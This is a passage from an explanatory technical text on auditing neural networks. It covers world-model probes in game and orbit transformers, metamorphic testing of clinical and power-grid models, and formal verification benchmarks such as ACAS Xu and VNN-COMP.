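*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called the inductive bias probe, which needs no access to activations. A learner's inductive bias is the characteristic way it generalises beyond its examples. For example, a chess player who hears that White is winning in some position will assume the same when a different order of moves leads to that position. The probe checks whether a trained network generalises in this way.

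For Othello, the researchers took ten-move openings and gave each distinct board a label of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples and had it label others. They did this 100 times with fresh coin tosses, then compared the labels that each copy gave to pairs of new inputs. The labels are random, so there is no right answer for a board that was not in the 100 examples, but there are right and wrong patterns. Let φ(x) be the true board after the moves x, and let m_D be the network after fine-tuning on the dataset D. The first measure is how often two inputs with the same board get the same prediction:

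R-IB = P[m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′)]

The second is how often two inputs with different boards get different predictions:

D-IB = P[m_D(X) ≠ m_D(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′)]

A network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second, so both are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They also tried a much simpler domain, in which a walker on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays in place.

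| Domain and network | Same state, same prediction | Different state, different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions, LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Five positions, transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer without training on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, Mamba (a newer recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Othello, Mamba without training on games | 0.30 | 0.93 |

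On the line of five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal step, but the transformer often treated two routes to the same position differently. In Othello, training on 20 million games did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

The researchers found that this is probably because two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so a network trained only to predict the next move gains nothing by telling them apart. All the trained networks tended to group such boards together. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the true one. Grouping boards this way is good enough for predicting moves but not for counting discs. Networks that scored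 better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned to say which player had more discs.

These results are compatible with the successful edits to OthelloGPT's board. The edits show that the network uses a representation of the board for the task it was trained on, while the probe measures whether that representation guides it on a new task. The probe also depends on fine-tuning, and training on 100 examples might fail to make use of an accurate board representation in the network. A low score is therefore stronger evidence about how the network will adapt than about what it contains.

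### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

The main experiment in the same paper is modelled on the history of astronomy. Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

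Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and represented each system as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen.

Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities fully determine what happens next. If the transformer had learned this, it should have easily learned any simple function of those quantities. It did badly on a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The team then fine-tuned it to predict forces, supplying the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. Its predictions for the other 99% were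 poor. A basic method that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well with the same amount of data, so the labels were enough for a learner that represented the state correctly.

To see what law the transformer's predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that had the true state as its input, but for the transformer it found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance.

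The force on a planet depends on its mass, which no model could work out from the positions because it hardly affects the orbit. The researchers therefore included the true force at two points of each test orbit. Since the masses stay the same, a model that followed Newton's law could have calculated the rest from the changing distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the results were about as bad. The poor predictions are stronger evidence than the strange formulas. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it finds even when the numbers are erratic, so the five formulas may mean only that the predicted forces followed no simple law.

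### Newton's force from a network with a short memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word in a vocabulary. Each token starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The published network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from its tokens had an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect), which turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances this badly can hardly calculate a force that depends on the square of the distance.

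In small experiments on simple waves, the error in this internal map followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

When the number of bins (V) doubles, keeping the map equally good requires about 2.2 times as many training tokens (D).

The researchers next supplied the coordinates as plain numbers instead of bins. Small errors then built up as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much less sensitive to its own mistakes. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than the best version with bins, whatever the size of the training set.

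Even then, when the network could use the last 100 positions, its activations matched Kepler's account better than Newton's. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9).

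A general-purpose transformer trained only to predict positions can learn to represent the force accurately, so the earlier failure was not inevitable. But the researchers limited the network's memory to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before it. Someone studying a system with unknown laws could not have made that choice with confidence. Held-out accuracy would not have led them to it either, because the network with the longer memory predicted orbits better.

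The task was also easier because every planet in this study orbited a star of the same mass, whereas the stars' masses in the original data varied tenfold. Two positions don't reveal the star's mass, so remembering only two would not have been enough for the original data. Probes can show only that the force is present in the activations, not that the network would apply Newton's law to a new problem, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about inferring the second from the first. Christou, Kar and colleagues improved a planetary transformer's forecasts by also training it to predict angular momentum, but found that better readings of a physical quantity do not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

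The network that fits ellipses has learned a correct description of one planet orbiting one star, since Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law give the same orbit in that case. If conditions change, for instance because a second star passes close by, Newton's law can still be used to calculate the planet's path, but the ellipse fitted to the old orbit no longer predicts it.

### Chess moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply

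Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, applied a stricter and simpler standard, which is that a model should never break a rule. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a legal sequence of moves s, and let m(s) be the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s after which a legal move exists.

Observing correct moves, however many, cannot prove that a model is sound, because a single counterexample would disprove it. A model can be sound even if there are legal moves it would never play. Soundness is achievable in theory, but no learner can be sure of recovering the complete rules from examples alone, even in some domains much simpler than chess.

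The researchers trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the three largest collections were excellent by the usual measure, the share of legal moves on held-out games, which ranged from 99.75% to 99.98%. Even at the lowest of these rates, one illegal move in 400, only about 16% of games in which the network made 70 moves would contain an illegal move if errors occurred at random.

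An adversary that made only legal moves then played White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings taken from that network's training games. Its most effective strategy was to pick the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This strategy forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained in the ordinary way on ten million random games, and in about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

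Those networks always played the move they rated most probable. The researchers also tested networks that chose each move at random from the four they rated most probable, as language models often do. The table gives the share of games in which networks trained by ordinary next-move prediction made an illegal move when choosing this way.

| Training games | White plays random legal moves | White tries to provoke an error |
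|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random games | 89% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random games | 70% | 96% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 95% | 99.8% |
| 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish | 33% | 79% |
| 16 million human games | 25% | 65% |

More data clearly helped, and the networks trained on large collections of purposeful games seemed the most reliable, partly because they had been tested on positions like those in their training data. When games began with 20 random legal moves, the adversary's success rate against the Lichess network, which again played its most probable move, rose from about 39% to 67%. After 60 random moves, it reached 86%. The researchers suggest that a network trained on sensible games gives high probability to only a few good moves, so it tends to return play to positions like those it was trained on. Many networks also became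 extremely unreliable after move 150, the limit in the training data, although the rules for moving pieces don't change at that point.

None of the 24 networks was sound. Two of the four training methods trained a probe for the position of the pieces together with the network, to improve its internal representation of the board and so reduce illegal moves, but this made almost no difference.

The team therefore examined whether the networks used the decoded board, and found little sign of it in most of them. In one attack, White chose the moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against the Lichess network, this produced an illegal move in only about 6% of games, compared with 29% when the network chose White's moves too. Only 19% of the illegal moves produced by the attack would have been legal on the decoded board, so the network played the other 81% even though the decoded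 board ruled them out. The changes to the activations that would most improve the probe were also almost unrelated to those that would most improve the choice of move.

This seems to contradict the Othello experiments, but the methods differ. The chess probes read the network's last layer, where the choice of move may be largely settled, and the researchers tested the link with attacks and gradients instead of editing the network's internal representation of the board. The chess networks may therefore use such a representation in earlier layers. Even so, when a probe decodes the correct state from a model, an auditor cannot assume that the model's next output will be consistent with that state. With other methods of inspecting a network's internals, it is also uncertain whether what they find affects the output.

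Training a network to output the board directly removes some of this uncertainty. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained four kinds of network on ten million human games to output the full position after every move, as 75 labels including the squares, castling rights and move counters. An answer is correct only if all 75 labels are. The largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million parameters, were correct for 99.95% to 99.99% of positions in new human games and 96.6% to 99.0% in random legal games of the same lengths. In random games that ran to their natural, longer lengths, the best network scored around 80%, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shorter random games fell to 61%. Some of that last drop could come from the move counters, since a wrong count makes an otherwise perfect board incorrect. But even with the true state as the training target, networks that were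 nearly perfect on human games differed widely in how well they followed the same rules elsewhere.

### When competence does require a world model

Under some conditions, good performance guarantees a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to pursue a goal they are given. In the paper's setting, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state never changes. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities.

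The agent must be competent at goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who can only watch which actions the agent takes for different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within 2.4 points if it can handle 1,001.

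The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part with probability 0.3. We tell the robot either to press the left button and then succeed in at most k of its next 20 attempts, or to press the right button and then succeed in more than k. When k is 5, more than five successes is the likelier outcome (58%), so a competent robot presses the right button. When k is 6, at most six is likelier (61%), so it presses the left button. From the switch at k = 6, we can infer that the probability is about 6/20, or 0.3. A robot that did not in some way encode this probability could not choose well for every value of k.

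The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not encode anything about P, because the same behaviour can be optimal whatever P is. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their method also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided that they did well on average at long ones. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour as a whole contains information about P, but the researchers note that the agent may not use it to plan.

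*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to worlds that the agent cannot fully see. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at. In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has, an oddity the paper acknowledges. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without any model of the hidden states.

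A chest X-ray classifier does not satisfy the premises of these theorems because it takes no actions and has only one fixed task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in each theorem of this type, the world model comes from querying the agent across many known tasks or domains. The orbit transformer also had just one task, predicting the next position, and it did badly when its developers gave it a second. The chess networks did choose moves, but only with the immediate goal of continuing a game plausibly.

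The theorems also require competence at every goal in a set, while a held-out test measures only average performance. A predictor that was accurate for every state and every action would be a world model by definition, but a model can score well on average despite making errors on rare states or using a shortcut that seldom fails. Records also contain few examples of actions that people rarely take, which is a particular difficulty for learned models of patients.

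Real agents are also better at some tasks than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore replaces the single guarantee for the whole world with separate guarantees for individual transitions. Each guarantee depends on how well the agent does at goals that involve that transition. An auditor using this approach could vouch only for the parts of a model's domain where its competence had been tested.

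## What can be tested or proved when nobody has written down the correct behaviour?

Balogh and Jelasity could count a chess network's mistakes because a short program can decide whether a move is legal. No such program can decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, so an auditor who gives a pneumonia model new images has no correct answers to compare with the model's. Elaine Weyuker calls a program "non-testable" if nobody can determine its correct output or if checking its output would take impractical effort. In medicine the usual obstacle is effort. A CT scan can settle one patient's case, but an auditor may want to test a model on a hundred thousand altered images.

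One remedy Weyuker discussed was to have a second team write the program independently, then compare the two programs' outputs. This works less well for learned models, because networks trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, as Lockfisch and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer may still know a property it must have. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 37° can check that a calculator gives the same value for the sine of 143°, because sin(x) = sin(180° − x). An auditor can test a partial requirement like this on many inputs, or sometimes prove it for every input in a range.

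### Comparing a model's answers with each other

A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. When the input changes in a known way, the outputs must be related in a known way. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes the method as checking relationships between several runs of a program, without needing a known correct output. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, give two common forms for patient records. Let f(x) be the predicted risk for a record x, x′ the altered record, and ε a small tolerance.

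Monotone: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

Invariant: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

One example of a monotone relation is that adding ten years to a patient's age should not lower the predicted risk of dying in intensive care. An example of an invariant relation is that changing the field for race should not change a sepsis prediction. D'Amour and colleagues also tested an invariant relation when they shifted kidney patients' records by a few hours.

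For a chest X-ray, an obvious candidate is contrast. Scanners differ in it and radiologists adjust it on screen, so a modest change should not alter the diagnosis. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, changed contrast by stretching or shrinking pixel values around the image's average:

new value = average + k × (old value − average)

If the average is 100 and k is 1.1, a pixel of 140 becomes 144 and one of 60 becomes 56, and a radiologist would hardly notice. If k is 0.2, the same two pixels become 108 and 92, which makes the picture almost uniformly grey, and a faint shadow on the lung could vanish. Mansur and colleagues used values of k from 0.2 to 2.5, so some of their changes may not be harmless. A radiologist has to decide which values are.

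One study tested four networks that convert an X-ray into a list of numbers, or vector, for a small classifier to use. The tests included noise, brightness changes and deliberate attacks. The similarity between the vectors for an image and its altered copy fell as low as 0.33, where 1 means no change in direction. Training the small final layers on both clean and altered images raised the similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case. But the training used the same kinds of alteration as the tests, so the result is weak evidence that the method works for other kinds.

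Average accuracy can hide violations of a requirement that a model's answers stay the same. *FOSSIL* (2025) reports that a classifier for mpox, a disease with a visible rash, kept an AUROC above 0.975 when researchers changed the brightness or contrast of its photographs, blurred them or compressed them. That is reassuring about the model as a whole, but it doesn't show that each patient kept the same diagnosis. If a change corrects five answers and makes five others wrong, accuracy is unchanged even though ten patients got a different answer. *TestifAI* (2026) scores a classifier by the share of test inputs on which it remains correct after a change, which requires a label for every input. Comparing the model's answers before and after the change requires no labels, so a hospital could run the contrast test on yesterday's scans before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

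A relation can itself be wrong. Wu and colleagues propose that a fall in blood pressure below a stated level should never lower an intensive care patient's predicted risk of deterioration. For a separate heart disease model, they propose that a rise in resting blood pressure should never lower the predicted risk. Both relations are sensible, but they acknowledge that the heart disease one may not hold for every group of patients, and they had not yet asked clinicians to review their relations. Invariance tests can only supplement a measurement of accuracy, because a model that classifies every patient as healthy would pass all of them.

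### One power grid, described in thirteen equivalent ways

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically whether two inputs must have the same answer. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, used this to test neural networks that help plan how electricity grids run. The task is to choose each generator's output and the voltages around the grid so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, without exceeding the limits of any line or generator. The equations are fully known but slow to solve, so researchers train networks to approximate the solution. They usually test these networks on held-out scenarios that all use one file format and one set of conventions.

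A file that describes a power grid contains many arbitrary choices. Whoever writes it has to number the buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), list the lines in some order, and pick one bus as the zero point for voltage angles. The physical equations contain only differences between angles, so moving the zero point doesn't affect the real grid. Peng and Nair defined 13 changes to the file that leave the real grid the same. Eight alter labels, order, direction or reference points, and the other five alter how equipment is recorded, for example by listing one customer's demand as two halves at the same bus.

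Let d be a grid file, T the change, f the network, and P the step that translates the new answer back into the original numbering and reference angle. A consistent network satisfies

P f(T d) = f(d)

The researchers measured the average difference between the two sides for voltage size, voltage angle and the two components of generator output, and counted a violation if the largest of the four was above 0.000001. They also checked many of the changes with a conventional solver before attributing a violation to a network. All 162 pairs of solutions in the main set of checks converged, but the researchers left out one change on one small grid because its two costs differed by about seven parts in a billion, above the limit of one part in a billion.

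The study examined 17 configurations, but only two were trained models, GridSFM from Microsoft (15 million parameters) and LUMINA from Argonne National Laboratory (2.4 million). The other 15 had random weights and were included to show which designs guarantee consistency regardless of training. Six of the 13 relations failed in every configuration. Each configuration still violated at least four relations when the tolerance was loosened a thousandfold, so rounding error does not explain the failures.

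The table shows the two trained models. The discrepancies come from the worst of five grids, which range from 14 to 4,661 buses. The last column shows how much each change altered the running cost implied by GridSFM's answer, as a share of the solver's cost.

| Change to the description | GridSFM discrepancy | LUMINA discrepancy | Median change in GridSFM's implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the list of generators, loads or shunts | within tolerance | within tolerance | about 0% |
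| Renumber the buses | 0.279 | within tolerance | 2.2% |
| Reorder the rows of a table of connections | 0.780 | within tolerance | 23.4% |
| Reverse a line's stored direction | 0.326 | 0.299 | 4.0% |
| Swap the ends of a transformer | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.08% |
| Move the zero for voltage angles | 0.438 | 0.182 | 7.4% |
| Rescale a voltage field irrelevant to the answer | 0.397 | 0.513 | 3.5% |
| Reorder separate grids and move their zeros | 0.675 | 0.124 | 51.3% |
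| Add a second grid with no connection to the first | 0.680 | within tolerance | 50.2% |
| Split one device into two halves | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.01% |
| Replace one line with two equivalent parallel lines | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.04% |
| Record a load as a fixed generator | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Add a device that does nothing | 0.104 | 0.023 | 0.1% |

The discrepancies may be in different units from row to row, so comparing them with the tolerance is safer than comparing them with one another. GridSFM's developers also say it was trained on grids of 500 to 4,661 buses, and two of the five test grids were smaller. The costs are hypothetical because none of the predictions met the physical constraints closely enough to count as a workable plan. Two different answers might also both be acceptable, since the problem can have several local optima. Even so, the study establishes that the answer depended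 on choices with no physical meaning. Reordering the rows of a table changed GridSFM's implied cost by almost a quarter, and a test set in which every file used the usual order could not have revealed this.

Training had not removed any of the failures. In most comparisons the trained models' discrepancies were larger than those of random-weight copies, by a median factor of 7.5 for GridSFM and 6.2 for LUMINA. This comparison overstates the problem, because a random network can give nearly the same output for every input and so look consistent.

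Peng and Nair traced GridSFM's problem to the program that prepares the data, which the network's weights don't include. They found four likely causes:

- The program summarises the grid by electrical distance to as many as 64 landmark buses, and chooses them partly by their number in the file.
- When it combines lines and transformers in one list, an indexing bug makes it count tables where it should count connections.
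- It records the direction of an estimated flow as a category, so when the flow is almost zero, rounding noise decides the category.
- It describes the loops in the grid in a way that depends on the order of the rows.

To check this, they took one 500-bus scenario with renumbered buses and replaced the intermediate values with those from the original file. On the scale they used here, the discrepancy stayed at about 30.5 when they replaced the features of buses and loops, but fell to 0.00005 when they also replaced the record of which lines belong to which loops. Under other changes, the same replacements left considerable discrepancies. LUMINA handled every reordering of the file, but it processed each line in its stored direction, so reversing a line changed the result.

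GridSFM's developers could repair these faults by choosing landmarks without using the numbering, counting the connections correctly, treating tiny flows as zero and describing loops independently of row order. Nobody has tested these repairs on GridSFM yet. The network may have adapted to the faulty features, so the developers would probably have to retrain it after each repair and check its accuracy again.

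The researchers tested a more general remedy, training on altered descriptions. They trained four kinds of network on a 500-bus grid, with and without randomly applying the relations during training. Error on altered files fell by 87% for one network, 42% for LUMINA's design and 1% for a third, and rose by 3% for the fourth. Most of the 87% drop had another cause. That network used eigenvectors of the grid's connection matrix, and an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is equally valid. The graphics-processor software used in training and the ordinary-processor software used in the audit chose differently between the two versions. Switching between the two software systems raised the error from 0.0125 to 0.0885 with the same trained weights. After the new training, the typical discrepancy for all four networks was still at least hundreds of times the tolerance.

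Without the published weights and code, Peng and Nair could have detected the inconsistencies but not located the indexing bug.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

Passing tests cannot prove that a relation holds for untested inputs, although a single violation refutes it. Formal verification tries to determine whether the relation holds for every input in a stated region. This is possible because a network performs a fixed set of arithmetic operations, and it is easiest when the only non-linear step is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

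Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

f = ReLU(2x − y) − ReLU(x) + 1

Suppose f must never fall below 0.4. At the four corners of the square, f is 1, 1, 1 and 2. All four values meet the requirement, but they don't prove that f meets it on the rest of the edges or in the interior.

The simplest proof method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and upper bound at each step. Here 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on f is therefore 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, and the method can't confirm the requirement. The bound is correct but too low, because it combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, and no single x produces both.

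A verifier can instead split the problem into two cases by the sign of 2x − y and keep that sign as a constraint in each case.

- If 2x − y ≥ 0, then f = (2x − y) − x + 1 = x − y + 1. The constraint means that x is at least y/2, so f is at least 1 − y/2, which is at least 0.5.
- If 2x − y ≤ 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and f = 1 − x. The constraint means that x is at most y/2, so x is at most 0.5 and f is again at least 0.5.

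The minimum is 0.5, at x = 0.5 and y = 1, and the requirement holds everywhere in the square. Without the constraint, the lowest value in each half would be 0 again.

Splitting gets slow because every ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases. Thirty of them can produce about a billion combinations, and 300 about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of this work. They needn't split ReLU(x) in the example, since x is never negative, and they stop splitting a branch once they have proved the property there. They also look for better bounds before splitting. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. With α = ½ in the example, f ≥ ½(2x − y) − x + 1 = 1 − y/2, which proves the minimum of 0.5 without splitting. The program α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes and splits when they aren't enough.

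No known method verifies every network quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes test problems that encode logic puzzles as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Every known algorithm for such puzzles can take exponentially long in the worst case, so a verifier that was always fast would also be a breakthrough in computer science. Another set of problems contains pairs of networks that compute the same function. In each pair, one network is a rewritten version of the other in which more ReLUs can change sign, which makes it harder to verify.

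For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that belongs to class c, and let f_j be the network's score for class j. The network is robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c and every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

This too is a metamorphic relation, with the difference that a proof covers every permitted change to the image at once.

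### Collision avoidance, where the requirements already existed

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard example of successful network verification. Engineers calculated its advice from an explicit model of how aircraft move and stored it in a large lookup table, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table using less memory. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict".

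Because all the inputs have physical meanings, researchers were able to write ten requirements that a pilot would understand. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 cases. Ladner and colleagues recount that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

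They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the requirements failed on networks trained to copy a table. Each counterexample is a set of five numbers, so an engineer can look up the nearest table entries and see whether training introduced the fault, the table already contained it, or the requirement was too strict. An auditor can't do this for a pneumonia model because it has no such table.

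Even here, each proof covers only one piece of advice at one moment. Showing that two aircraft stay apart while one follows one piece of advice after another also requires a model of how both aircraft move.

### What verifiers could and could not settle in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, gives each entrant a network, a property and a time limit. The program must prove the property or produce an input that violates it. The main track had 16 sets of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had 24 sets, with 3,373 cases in total. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled every case in one set of very small text classifiers, which made up almost a third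 of the total, and 91% of the rest.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
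| Traffic signs, with most weights limited to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 of 200 cases undecided for transformers two thousand times smaller, even though their designers had made them shallow and narrow to make verification easier. Current language models have many billions of parameters, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes severe problems of scale and specification in applying these methods to them directly.

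The power-flow set shows how proof can complement the kind of test Peng and Nair ran. Its properties state that, for every demand within a small range, the network's predictions don't break the physical constraints by more than a chosen amount. But its designers chose the ranges and amounts so that a simple search would not easily find a counterexample. The 62 proofs therefore show what the verifiers can do, but not that a grid operator would accept the constraint violations the properties allow.

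Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One set in the competition used networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a radius of 2 brightness steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. With a radius of 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. The set used in the competition included deliberately chosen hard cases, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60.

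Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, compared with 123 for the competition winner. But the designers of this test set had removed the cases for which they could find a counterexample, and they caution that the set may therefore fail to expose a verifier's false claims. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. The winner gave one wrong answer, on a set that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't quite match real networks, which round.

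### From ranges of pixels to pneumonia and pedestrians

Suppose a verifier proves that a network is robust to changes of up to one brightness step in each value of a small colour photograph of a pedestrian. The photograph has 3,072 values, and each may go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, so the proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, all of which look the same to a person. The proof does not cover a photograph of another pedestrian, or of the same pedestrian one step to the left, because many pixels would differ by far more than one brightness step.

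Proving robustness around a million photographs would give a million such regions, and a new photograph would almost certainly lie outside all of them. Covering new photographs would take a requirement that the network recognises *every* image of a pedestrian, and nobody can write down which images those are. Increasing the radius ε covers more images, but eventually makes the requirement wrong. A collapsed lung may appear on an X-ray as one faint line, and if ε is large enough to erase the line, the formula requires the same diagnosis with and without it. A network that reads both images correctly would then violate the requirement.

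Some researchers specify more meaningful changes than a shift in every pixel. One set of cases in the competition covers a camera moving through a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a generator network takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a road scene with a car at that distance. The property to prove is that the network under test estimates that distance correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12, but the proofs cover only the scenes this generator can draw. The generator is itself a learned model, and nobody has a specification of a realistic road scene to check it against.

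*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the same point about whole vehicles. Safety requirements concern objects, distances and events over time, and a proof about a network is useful in practice only when engineers can connect it to such a requirement. The paper proposes written contracts that state what a learned component assumes and what it should deliver.

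Checking partial properties is useful even without a complete specification. Engineers have never had a complete specification of a safe aircraft, but they still benefit from ruling out particular causes of crashes. Similarly, a tester can insist that a diagnosis survive a slight change of contrast without defining pneumonia, and can object to a grid plan that depends on the order of rows in a file without knowing the best plan. The indexing bug in GridSFM and the 47 failures in ACAS Xu were specific faults that engineers could investigate, and a high score on held-out data would not have identified them. A proof also rules out its fault throughout the stated region, including for inputs that no tester would have thought to try.

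The protection that a set of partial properties gives depends on what the people who wrote it knew. Ten requirements covered some of the most obvious dangers for ACAS Xu because the system has only five inputs and aviation experts know what can go wrong between two aircraft. With medical images, someone has to suspect a cue, such as the ink marks on the skin photographs, before they can require a model to ignore it.

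## Can a model be audited by looking inside it?

Examining a model's internals might reveal cues that no tester had thought to check for. For the results to be useful, auditors would have to describe those cues in terms that a doctor or engineer can judge, and show that changing a cue changes the output. They would also need some assurance that the list is reasonably complete, because they could find four harmless cues and still miss a fifth that decides the difficult cases.

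### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's output, usually as a coloured overlay. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that few research papers on medical image recognition do without one. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output f would change if pixel i became slightly brighter or darker:

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

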